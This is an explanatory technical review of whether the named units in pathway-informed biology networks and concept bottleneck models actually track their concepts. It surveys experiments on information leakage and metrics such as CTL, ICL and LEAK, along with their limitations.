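DrugCell has undergone more laboratory tests than most pathway networks. In *Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model*, Kuenzi, Park and colleagues (2020) trained it to predict how 1,235 tumour cell lines respond to 684 drugs. One part of the network takes mutations in 3,008 genes as input and represents each of 2,086 Gene Ontology processes with six hidden units.

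The team compared the states of these processes with protein measurements from 899 cell lines. For each process, they added up the signals of its member proteins and trained a separate model to predict that total from the process's state. The predictions were good for most processes, and the team used random groups of genes of the same size as a control. This is good evidence that the states contain relevant information, since DrugCell's training data included mutations but no protein levels. However, the separate model could reverse, rescale or combine the six units in each state, so its success does not show that any one unit rises when its process does. And because the target was a plain sum over the member proteins, the test could not show whether the states contain more information about a process than that sum does.

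For the drug experiments, Kuenzi and colleagues scored each process by how much better its state predicted the response to a drug than the states of its child processes did. For each of 25 drugs, they took the five highest-scoring processes and looked for a second drug that targets a gene in any of them. This produced 75 pairs that they expected to be synergistic, meaning that the two drugs have a greater effect together than expected from their separate effects. The five lowest-scoring processes produced 70 pairs that they expected not to be synergistic. In existing measurements from 39 cell lines, the 75 pairs showed significantly more synergy than the 70. A similar procedure identified effective combinations in human tumours grown in mice with an AUC of 0.75.

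They also used gene editing to imitate three drugs in breast cancer cells, disabling each drug's target along with genes from its high-scoring processes. For two of the drugs, this killed more cells than disabling the target along with genes from low-scoring processes. For the third, nutlin-3, there was no significant difference. The team had expected this, because nutlin-3 activates the protein p53, whereas their edit removed p53.

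These are demanding tests, and the drug-pair rule covered many drugs, so the team could not pick one flattering example. But the rule uses only a process's score and its list of genes, so it would select the same second drug if every state in the network had the opposite sign. It might also work with the wrong gene groups, since high scores can go to well-connected cancer genes whichever map is used, as Fortelny and Bock found in their T cell network. Kuenzi and colleagues trained ten control networks with shuffled genes, and applying the drug-pair rule to them would show whether the real groups matter.

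Experiments on the two highest-scoring processes for the drug paclitaxel gave opposite results. The first process, "Response to cAMP", was one of several linked to metabolism, and adding a drug that blocks sugar metabolism made paclitaxel more effective. The second was the tagging of proteins for destruction, and adding a drug that blocks this destruction made paclitaxel less effective. The team explained both results with known biology. The scores could be used to choose which processes to investigate, but not to predict whether interfering with them would make paclitaxel more or less effective.

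One process that scored highly for the drug trametinib was called "Labyrinthine development". The name puzzled the team until they looked at the process's genes, which included MAP2K1, MAPK1, GRB2 and FGFR2, all part of a signalling pathway well known in cancer. The genes made sense of the high score, but anyone who relied on the name would have been misled.

P-NET's laboratory results concern individual genes. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* reports that the network implicated MDM4 and FGFR1 in advanced disease and that in vitro experiments (outside a living body) supported both findings. These findings are useful, but they do not test the names of the pathway units, because the gene units would be accurately named under any pathway map.

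DCell's pathway results also mainly concern how important each pathway is for prediction. In *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function*, Ma, Yu and colleagues trained the network on several million yeast genotypes. They report that 484 of its 2,526 cellular subsystems account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. This leaves open whether the subsystems' activations follow the processes they are named after.

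### Measurements that were never training targets

The most direct check is to measure the quantity a unit is named after and compare the two. Kontolati and colleagues did this with simulated plants, training a network to predict how long a bud takes to grow out from the plant's genes. Its four named parts stood for three hormones and a sugar, and each received only the genes known to affect that substance. On 20,000 plants that the network had not seen, the correlations between its internal values and the true levels, ignoring sign, were:

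| Substance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sucrose | 0.93 |
| Auxin | 0.88 |
| Cytokinin | 0.87 |
| Strigolactone | 0.15 |

The team reports results for all four substances, so the successes were not selectively reported. The signs of the correlations flipped at random between training runs, but their sizes stayed stable. The strigolactone unit was wired as accurately as the others, so correct wiring alone did not make its value follow the substance. Changes in strigolactone had little effect on growth in this simulation, so training put little pressure on the network to represent it well.

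The team's maize networks had about 1,000 gene units for each trait, and some correlated well with the measured expression of their genes. The team didn't train the networks to predict expression, but used it to help determine the wiring, connecting a genetic variant to a gene if the variant helped to predict that gene's expression. A simple weighted sum of those variants might therefore correlate with expression too. Even with this advantage, the unit for the gene zap1 correlated poorly with the gene's measured expression, although the unit had the second-largest influence on the network's predictions of flowering time.

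## Extra information hidden in units trained on concept labels

The strigolactone unit had no target in training, so its value's failure to follow its name is unsurprising. In concept bottleneck models, training compares each concept unit with labels, and anyone with labelled test images can measure the unit's accuracy. But a unit can meet the tracking requirement by matching its concept label on every image and still fail exclusivity because it also carries information about something else, which the label predictor can use.

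### How a perfect unit can name the class

Suppose a model sorts pictures of ten kinds of object, such as oranges, coins and clocks, all equally common and all round. The true value of the concept "round" is always 1, so it gives no information about the class. Now suppose the "round" unit outputs 0.55 for every orange, 0.60 for every coin, and so on in steps of 0.05, with 0.99 for the tenth class. Every output is above 0.5, so the unit counts as correct on every picture, but the label predictor can read the class straight off the number. In terms of mutual information,

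I(C; Y) = 0, while I(Ĉ; Y) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

This is the maximum possible information about ten equally common classes. Rounding the output to 1 removes all of it.

The concept loss discourages an output of 0.55. When the concept is present and the unit outputs p, the usual loss is −ln p, which is lowest when p is 1. But ten outputs from 0.990 to 0.999 separate the classes just as well, and their average loss is only about 0.0055. Knowing the class reduces the task loss to zero, from ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for guessing among ten classes. A joint model therefore gains from the hidden code unless λ, the weight on concept errors, is above about 400, and even then training could lower the concept loss by moving the ten values closer to 1. Koh and colleagues used weights of 1 and 0.01. Some models pass on raw scores instead of probabilities, which makes the small differences between outputs easier to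 use, because 0.990 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which rewards a model when the unit's value predicts the concept but doesn't require the reverse. The paper's alternative also trains a predictor of the unit's value from the concept. If the unit encodes extra information by outputting 0.55 for some round objects and 0.95 for others, the value can't be predicted from roundness alone, so the added requirement penalises the hidden code.

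### Units that depend on the wrong pixels

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that concept units do not work as their names suggest. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit's output, to examine models trained on the bird photographs. For the wing pattern units, the important pixels covered the whole bird. For leg colour, none of the three saliency methods highlighted the legs. Joint and independent training gave the same result.

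The team warns that saliency methods may not suit concept units. The labels could also be responsible, because they are the same for every bird of a species. A unit can therefore always predict its label correctly by recognising the species, and a bird's head may identify its species better than a leg hidden in grass. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that concept units can learn the right image features when the labels are accurate and the concepts do not always occur together.

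*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* introduces three ways to measure what it calls locality, meaning that a concept predictor relies on features relevant to its concept. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, the paper showed that soft concept values may lack this property.

Margeloiu's team ran the one-concept test mentioned in the first section on knee x-rays, training a separate model for each concept. These are the errors in the severity grade, with the one-concept figures averaged over the ten concepts:

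| What the label predictor uses | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model's concept values | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model's concept values | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model's concept values | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept unit does almost as well as one with ten. Whatever the unit is named, it mostly encodes the severity of the arthritis.

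The researchers concluded that sequential and independent models perform much like the true concept and that their training does not encourage leakage. But the sequential model had lower error than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, and equal error for the other. The differences were mostly small, but a concept unit that contained only its concept should not have lower error than the concept itself.

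### Leakage without joint training

Leakage occurs even in sequential training, where the concept encoder finishes training before the task labels are used, so nothing trains it to encode them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A label predictor given the true concept values could only guess, but one given the encoder's soft values was right 69% of the time.

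The encoder had learned to give every image a low probability of being a 4, but that probability still varied between images. It depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies with the image's other features. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the two units had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component, the single direction along which the images vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

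So a concept unit's usefulness is not evidence that the concept itself is related to the answer. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts Parkinson's disease from a unit for increased tremors. The unit could be highly predictive even in data where tremors and Parkinson's have no significant correlation.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the problem to points on a plane. They drew the points from four groups centred at different heights and chose the labels so that the concept would be easy to learn but useless for predicting the answer. If the concept unit simply applies the logistic function to a point's height, the centres of the groups get these values:

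| Height | True concept | Answer | Soft value | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The hard value leaves both answers equally likely, but each soft value identifies one group and therefore one answer. Over 20 repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5%, which is chance, with hard concepts. On a version of the digit test, the figures were 67.3% and 50.5%.

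The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another simulation by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9% when its concept units passed on raw scores, and 89.5% when a logistic function first converted the scores to values between 0 and 1. Both figures overstate how well the concepts alone predict the answer.

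### Concepts missing from the list

Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that the answer depends on. Suppose there are three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and the answer is "yes" when at least two are true. Someone who knows only the first two can be certain when they agree, which happens half the time, and has to guess when they differ. The best possible accuracy is therefore

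0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint model with units for only the first two concepts. The best possible AUC using those two concepts alone is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each unit still predicted its own concept, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Each also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that carried only its own concept would score 0.5.

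Adding a spare, unnamed unit did not solve the problem. It did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units still predicted that concept with AUCs of about 0.7. Even with all three concepts labelled, each unit predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of about 0.65.

Removing correlations between units is not enough either, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another holds its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening, a training method that decorrelates units, to digit images with the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They could still predict each concept from units assigned to the others.

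Retraining a model may not expose leakage, since the copies can agree with one another because they all leak in the same way. When joint bird models start from the same pre-trained image network, separately trained copies can encode the extra information so similarly that one copy's label predictor can use another's concept values. Much of that information seems to be in concepts that are almost always true or almost always false, as "round" was.

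### Shuffling the concept labels

A network with a random pathway map still receives real gene measurements, so nobody can say in advance how well it ought to predict. The shuffled-concept control has a known pass mark. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Seokhun Park retrained four kinds of model after replacing each training example as follows:

(xᵢ, cᵢ, yᵢ) → (xᵢ, c_π(i), yᵢ)

Here π is a random reordering of the training examples. Every image xᵢ keeps its correct answer yᵢ but gets all the concept labels of another image. Each concept stays as common as before, and concepts that tended to occur together still do, but the labels no longer contain information about the image or the answer. If a model predicts only from the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance.

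Park used two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. Chance is 0.10 for the first and 0.01 for the second. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Model | Concept values passed on | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 or 1 | 0.620 | 0.010 |
| Latent class | 0 or 1 | 0.655 | 0.010 |
| Stochastic | 0 or 1 | 0.643 | 0.050 |
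| Label-free | Continuous | 0.648 | 0.653 |

Park's latent class model learns typical combinations of concepts, and the stochastic model learns how concepts vary together. The label-free model takes its targets from the similarity scores of a vision-language model, so Park shuffled those scores instead of yes-or-no labels. On CIFAR-10, the hard and stochastic models scored about 0.13, close to chance, and the label-free model again did almost as well with shuffled scores as with real ones.

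The label-free model's accuracy on these tasks evidently does not depend on what its concepts mean, probably because its units are combinations of features from a frozen image network. Units trained on shuffled targets have almost nothing to learn, so their outputs should barely vary between images. But the model then standardises each unit, which scales even tiny variations up to the same size as any other unit's, and the label predictor can recover the class from hundreds of such units.

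Park had to switch off one safeguard to get this result. The label-free method normally discards concepts that its units fail to learn, and with shuffled targets it would have discarded all of them. The safeguard would stop a developer from using a model with completely scrambled concepts, but even with it on, the accuracy of an ordinary label-free model is not evidence that its predictions depend on what its concepts mean.

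The stochastic model's accuracy of 0.050 is five times chance, but far below its accuracy with real labels. The comparison leaves out the ordinary soft model with joint training, the kind that leaked the most in the 2021 experiments.

A model can also score at chance on this control and still have misleading units. If labels are assigned by species, a hard "black wings" unit can learn to detect crows. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to crows as well as to wings, so the model still falls to chance. The control detects only information that bypasses the labels, so it misses species information that the labels carry.

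### Why random concepts can predict the answer

In another control, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight, added up the weighted pixels of an image, and marked the concept true if the total fell below a random cutoff. The task was again to tell odd digits from even, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values |
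|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that received the pixels directly reached 99%. The soft values always did better than the hard ones, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. But the hard values also did far better than chance, although they contained nothing beyond the true values of the random concepts. Each hard value shows only which side of an arbitrary line an image falls on, but many together narrow down where the image lies. All the weights were positive, so every concept depended roughly on how much ink the digit contained. This overlap may explain why the hard values did almost no better with 100 concepts than with 50.

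Vision-language models make the reason for the soft result easy to see, because their score for a phrase is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the picture. Suppose there are just two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and the best way to tell cats from dogs is to calculate v₁ − 3v₂. Two nonsense phrases happen to give the scores

s₁ = v₁ + v₂ and s₂ = v₁ − v₂

Then 2s₂ − s₁ = v₁ − 3v₂. A label predictor with weights of −1 and 2 on the scores of the nonsense phrases separates cats from dogs exactly as well as one that uses the original numbers. Almost any other pair of phrases would work, as long as one score is not a multiple of the other. In the same way, one can recover a list of d numbers from the scores of d random phrases. Fewer phrases are often enough to tell ten classes apart, because the classes may differ mainly in a few directions and random projections roughly preserve the distances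 between points.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested this with phrases made of one to five random dictionary words, in the style of "river bright stone". Their vision-language model describes each picture with 512 numbers. They compared a standard flat bottleneck, in which every class can use every concept, with a tree that reaches its answer in steps, for instance by first separating animals from vehicles. Each branching point in the tree has its own share of the concepts. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

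| Random phrases in total | Flat bottleneck | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

A classifier that uses all 512 numbers directly gets 94.6% accuracy. With a budget of 60 concepts, the flat bottleneck reached 89.2% with random phrases and 90.9% with phrases a language model wrote for the task. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from its accuracy about whether the phrases mattered. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a thousand random phrases gave 72.8%, against 73.0% for the direct classifier.

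The meaning of the concept phrases matters on some tasks. When a model classified 200 bird species using 400 concepts, its accuracy was 65.1% with real phrases and 52.2% with random ones. The species differ in small details, and phrases written to describe those details seem to provide useful directions that random phrases don't.

The tree's accuracy with random phrases seems to stay low because each decision has fewer of them to use. With 64 phrases in total, each of its four branching points gets about 16. Flat models with 16 random phrases scored 72% in one set of runs and 77% in another, close to the tree's 76%. When each branching point had 64 random phrases, the tree reached 89%. The tree's advantage is that, with 60 phrases in total, using real phrases instead of random ones raises its accuracy from 76.5% to 91.6%, so high accuracy with few phrases is better evidence that the phrases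 matter.

A correct classification is still weak evidence about any single concept used to reach it. Wang and Paschke's tree correctly classified a picture of the clean and jerk, a weightlifting move, but one of the most active concepts in that decision was "child-sized cleaning tool". They suspect that the word "clean" in the class name was responsible.

### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

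If many arbitrary concepts can stand in for meaningful ones, one response is to allow only a few per decision. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which includes a theoretical analysis of random concept layers, proposes reporting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number a model uses to predict each class. Comparing models at the same low number makes it harder for one to score higher by combining small amounts of information from hundreds of units.

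Limiting the number of effective concepts lowered accuracy in Wang and Paschke's tests on CIFAR-10. A flat model fell from 91.4% to 85.9% when it was cut from 57 effective concepts to 5. The tree, which used only 7 to begin with, lost one percentage point.

Limiting the number of concepts does not keep out extra information if each concept simply stands for a class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this with VLG-CBM, the model introduced alongside the limit, by replacing every concept name with random text but keeping the assignment of concepts to classes. VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from another AI model, which searches for each concept only in pictures of the classes that concept is assigned to. If a nonsense phrase is assigned to the class "cat", every picture labelled with that phrase shows a cat, and the unit learns to detect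 cats. The paper gives examples in which VLG-CBM predicts the right class from just one or two nonsense concepts.

The researchers tested a version of VLG-CBM that searches for every concept in every picture, which prevents information from leaking in this way. The weakness may also help explain why Debole and colleagues measured little leakage in VLG-CBM on one data set but a great deal on photographs of faces.

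### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts remove everything that a soft value adds to a yes or no. This need not cost much accuracy. In the main experiments of *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, which used smaller image networks than the shuffling test, the hard version of a standard model was slightly less accurate than the soft version on all three sets of photographs:

| Data | Soft | Hard | Latent class (also hard) |
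|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

The latent class model passes on only 0s and 1s and still does better than the soft model, probably because it uses the relationships between concepts to predict each one more accurately. But these data sets have 112 to 892 concepts. With a short list that leaves out something important, hard concepts should lose much more accuracy, as in the three-concept example, where no model with two concepts and no hidden extra information can exceed 75%.

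Hard concepts also discard uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set with two possible answers, in which the concept was impossible to determine for every point with one of those answers. Soft concepts gave 99.7% accuracy on it and hard concepts 51.9%. As a compromise, the team kept dropout on after training, ran the concept encoder many times on each point, rounded each result to 0 or 1, and averaged the rounded results. A point near the boundary then gets a value such as 0.5, while a clear case gets 0 or 1 regardless of its exact distance from the boundary.

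This method reached 95.2% on the uncertain points and stayed at chance (49.7%) on the four groups in the earlier table. Averaging the soft outputs without rounding them brought the leakage back (83.7%). Lockhart and colleagues treat the remaining signal as legitimate because it reflects real doubt about the concept. By the mutual-information definition it is still leakage, since the unit's value predicts the answer and the true concept does not. A doctor might well want a model to pass on doubt about a bone spur, but should know that the model may be using that doubt as evidence.

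Of the two ways to train the encoder and label predictor separately, only independent training does much against leakage. Sequential training fits the label predictor to the finished encoder's outputs, so the predictor can learn any code they contain, as the digit test showed. Independent training fits it to true concept values instead, so it never learns such a code. The "round" unit may still output 0.55 for oranges and 0.60 for coins, but the predictor was trained with a value of 1 for both and had no chance to learn what the difference stands for. The extra information is still in the unit, where it could mislead someone who reads the activation or reuses the unit in another model.

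Koh and colleagues' bird models were about four points less accurate with independent training than with joint training. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models on shorter and shorter lists of concepts, and the models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, lost more accuracy as the lists shrank. He argues that some leakage is worth keeping when a list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious. They say that if soft values predict the answer much better than hard values, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse for it, and experts should revise the list before anyone relies on the names.

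## Measuring how much extra information a unit carries

If a model predicts better from soft concept values than from hard ones, its units probably carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The comparison does not show which units carry it, or whether it concerns the answer or another concept. Leakage scores are meant to show both.

As in the first section, a unit leaks information about the answer Y if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where Ĉᵢ is the unit's value and Cᵢ the true value of its concept, i. It leaks information about another concept, j, if

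I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The right-hand sides are there because true concepts are informative too. Knees with bone spurs often have narrowed joints as well, so a unit that contained only the presence of bone spurs would still help to predict narrowing. Only the surplus is leakage. (Espinosa Zarlenga prints the second condition with i in place of j. No unit could meet that version, because nothing contains more information about a concept than the concept itself.)

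### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 100 knee x-rays, half of them from patients with severe arthritis, and the "bone spur" unit gives each x-ray one of four values:

| Unit value | Bone spur present? | Mild arthritis | Severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 36 | 4 |
| 0.4 | No | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 4 | 36 |

Rounding the unit's value gives the right concept every time, so its concept accuracy is 100%.

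Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Before anyone looks at an x-ray, the uncertainty about severity is H(0.5) = 1 bit. Of the 50 knees with a bone spur, 40 have severe arthritis, and of the 50 without one, 10 do. Someone who knows the true concept, whether the knee has a spur, can therefore predict severity with 80% confidence, which leaves H(0.8) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty. The concept provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about severity.

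Someone who sees the unit's value can do better. For the 80 x-rays with a value of 0.1 or 0.9, they can be 90% sure, and for the other 20 they can be 60% sure. The remaining uncertainty is

0.8 × H(0.9) + 0.2 × H(0.6) = 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.569 bits

The unit contains 0.431 bits about severity, and the surplus over the true concept is 0.153 bits.

### The concepts-task and interconcept scores

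Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turned these comparisons into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of a unit is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

and a model's score is the average over its units. Dividing by H(Y) expresses the surplus as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer. In the x-ray example H(Y) is 1 bit, so the score is 0.153.

Unlike the definition above, the interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares the information that two *units* share with the information that the two true concepts share. It divides the first by the entropies of the units and the second by the entropies of the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both by the entropies of the predicted concepts, so interconcept scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

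Comparing units only with each other can miss units whose meanings are swapped. If the "bone spur" unit detected narrowing and the "narrowing" unit detected bone spurs, the two units would share exactly as much information as the true concepts do, so their ICL would be zero. The car that confuses pedestrians with red lights could also have an ICL of zero. Checking each unit's concept accuracy would reveal the swap.

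Soft values rarely fall into four groups, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method. For each example, it finds the three examples closest on both quantities, then counts how many are equally close on just one of them. When the quantities are unrelated, many examples are close on one but far apart on the other. The estimate is higher when there are fewer such examples, as happens when one quantity largely determines the other. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) computes the scores with estimators of this kind on held-out test examples.

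These estimates depend on how many numbers represent a concept. Concept embedding models use a list of numbers for each concept, and Parisini and colleagues warn that comparing representations of different lengths can bias the result.

They tested the scores against how models behaved when someone corrected their concepts. Across experiments, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, so the scores account for between about 20% and about 70% of the variation between models. The correlation for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, so in at least one experiment the measure had no predictive value. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses it.

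Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four features of a model's design:

- The concept loss has too little weight.
- The concept representation can hold more than the concept.
- The concept set is incomplete.
- The label predictor has the wrong form for the task.

The last of these causes is easy to overlook. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a linear predictor cannot compute, training can still improve the answers by encoding that combination in the units. They advise removing these causes by weighting concept errors more heavily, completing the list of concepts, and choosing a label predictor flexible enough for the task. They found substantial leakage in concept embedding models whatever settings they used.

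### A small average can hide a large leak

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured CTL on three data sets of photographs. Hard models had almost no CTL. Soft models had more, especially on the two data sets whose concepts are object parts that many classes share.

One of those data sets, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concept values got the class right about 12% of the time, and the hard models did slightly worse, at 9% to 10%. The standard soft model reached 71%, so most of its accuracy must come from information that the true concepts do not contain. Its concept accuracy was 99%, which counts against Alshami and colleagues' suggestion that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much soft models leak.

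CTL can understate such a leak because it averages over units. If 40 units each contained a different 2.5% of the information needed to identify the class, together they could identify it perfectly, yet the average score would be at most 0.025. To avoid this problem, researchers can compare the accuracy achievable from the whole set of units with the accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this kind of comparison and the shuffled-concept control instead of information scores.

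### Asking what the units add to the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat all the units together. They measure how much the units tell someone who already knows every true concept value:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Here C stands for all the true concepts and Ĉ for all the units.

Makonnen's measure can differ from CTL when a unit tracks its concept badly. Suppose bone spurs are the only concept on the list, but the "bone spur" unit detects joint narrowing, and each sign matches the severity of the arthritis 80% of the time, with independent errors. The unit and the true concept then each contain 0.278 bits about severity, so CTL is zero. But for someone who knows whether bone spurs are present, learning the unit's value reduces the remaining uncertainty about severity from 0.72 bits to 0.54, so Makonnen's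 measure is 0.18 bits. CTL misses this leak because the information the unit has lost about bone spurs cancels out what it has gained about narrowing. In the four-value example, where the unit's value always reveals the concept, both measures give 0.153 bits.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this extra information by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the units. The estimate is the difference between the classifiers' average errors, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

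They checked the method on synthetic data with 500 to 10,000 examples, in which they controlled how many input features determined the true concepts. The remaining features leaked into the units. As more features went into the concepts, less was left to leak, so the estimate should have fallen. Whether it did depended on the classifier:

| Classifier | Behaviour of the estimate |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | Fell consistently, rarely negative |
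| Small neural network | Fell clearly with little noise, erratic with more |
| Random forest (average of many decision trees) | Often barely changed, frequently negative |

The estimate can be negative, even though an amount of information cannot. This can happen when the second classifier fits accidental patterns in its additional inputs and so does worse than the first on new examples. The estimate can also be too high, which is harder to notice. If the first classifier fails to learn how the true concepts determine the answer, and the units present the same facts in a form that is easier to use, the second classifier will do better even without leakage. Such an estimate therefore means little unless the paper also names the classifier.

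In most of these tests, the team constructed the unit values directly instead of training a model. In a preliminary experiment with joint models trained on synthetic data, the estimate fell as they raised λ, the weight on concept errors. This fits Parisini's finding that weak concept supervision causes leakage.

### LEAK

Debole and colleagues developed another score, LEAK, to test models that learn concepts from vision-language models. Earlier tests, such as the digit test of Mahinpei and colleagues, relied on concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. In many tasks nobody knows which concepts are irrelevant, so LEAK ranks all concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, from weakest to strongest.

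It then trains two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first concept on the list, one using its true value and the other using the unit's value. It repeats this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on up to all k. Performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. If Fₗ is the score with the true values of the first l concepts and F̂ₗ the score with the units' values,

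LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σₗ max(F̂ₗ − Fₗ, 0), where Z = 1 − (1/k) Σₗ Fₗ

Dividing by Z makes the highest possible value 1. Here is an example with three concepts:

| Concepts used | F1, true values | F1, unit values | Gap counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.117 and Z is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333, so LEAK is 0.35. With all three concepts, the units do slightly worse than the true values, so a test that used only the complete list would have found no leakage.

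Hard units can also leak information through their mistakes. For example, a unit that falsely detects bone spurs mainly in severe cases helps to predict severity. Debole and colleagues count such mistakes as leakage only when they systematically improve predictions across the whole data set, since a single mistake may help by chance.

Because LEAK uses linear classifiers, it can count information as extra when the true concepts already contain it. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts determine the answer, but no linear classifier can compute it from their true values. If the units encoded the answer, LEAK would wrongly count that as extra information.

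### Irrelevant Concept Contribution

All these scores measure what someone could learn from the units. In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) instead say that leakage occurs when relevant information does not support a model's decision, and they measure it with a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. They used the metric to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and report that models can match the best image classifiers on common data sets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

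The paper describes this as the first metric to quantify leakage directly, though CTL, ICL and LEAK all appeared months earlier. It also defines leakage differently. Suppose a model identifies a crow partly from a perfectly accurate hard unit for "on a fence". The unit carries no information beyond its concept, so its CTL is zero, but the decision still depends partly on an irrelevant concept. A metric that measures only whether a concept is relevant could also miss a class code hidden in the "round" unit when the model recognises an orange, because roundness is relevant to oranges.

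### A near-zero score from unused concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pictures of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. They generate every robot from a list of body parts, so they know every concept value and the rule that determines the robot's type.

In one version, the training pictures include only six of ten foot types, and the concept list has a separate entry for each of those six. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots have a foot type that is not on the list, so the concept set is incomplete. These are the leakage scores for four kinds of model:

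| Model | How it represents a concept | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One probability | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | A list of numbers | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | A random quantity with a learned distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | A prediction made alongside the answer | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest scores, but it predicts the robot's type from the image, not from its concepts, until someone intervenes on a concept. Its units play no role in that prediction, so extra information in them would not improve it. A developer who chose the model with the least leakage would therefore choose one whose concepts explain none of its ordinary predictions. A score near zero supports a unit's name only if the prediction depends on the unit.

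A higher score also does not prove that the model uses the extra information. The standard model's label predictor learned from true concept values. When Skirzyński and colleagues rounded some of the model's concept predictions to 0 or 1, its accuracy did not change, even though its CTL was 0.052.

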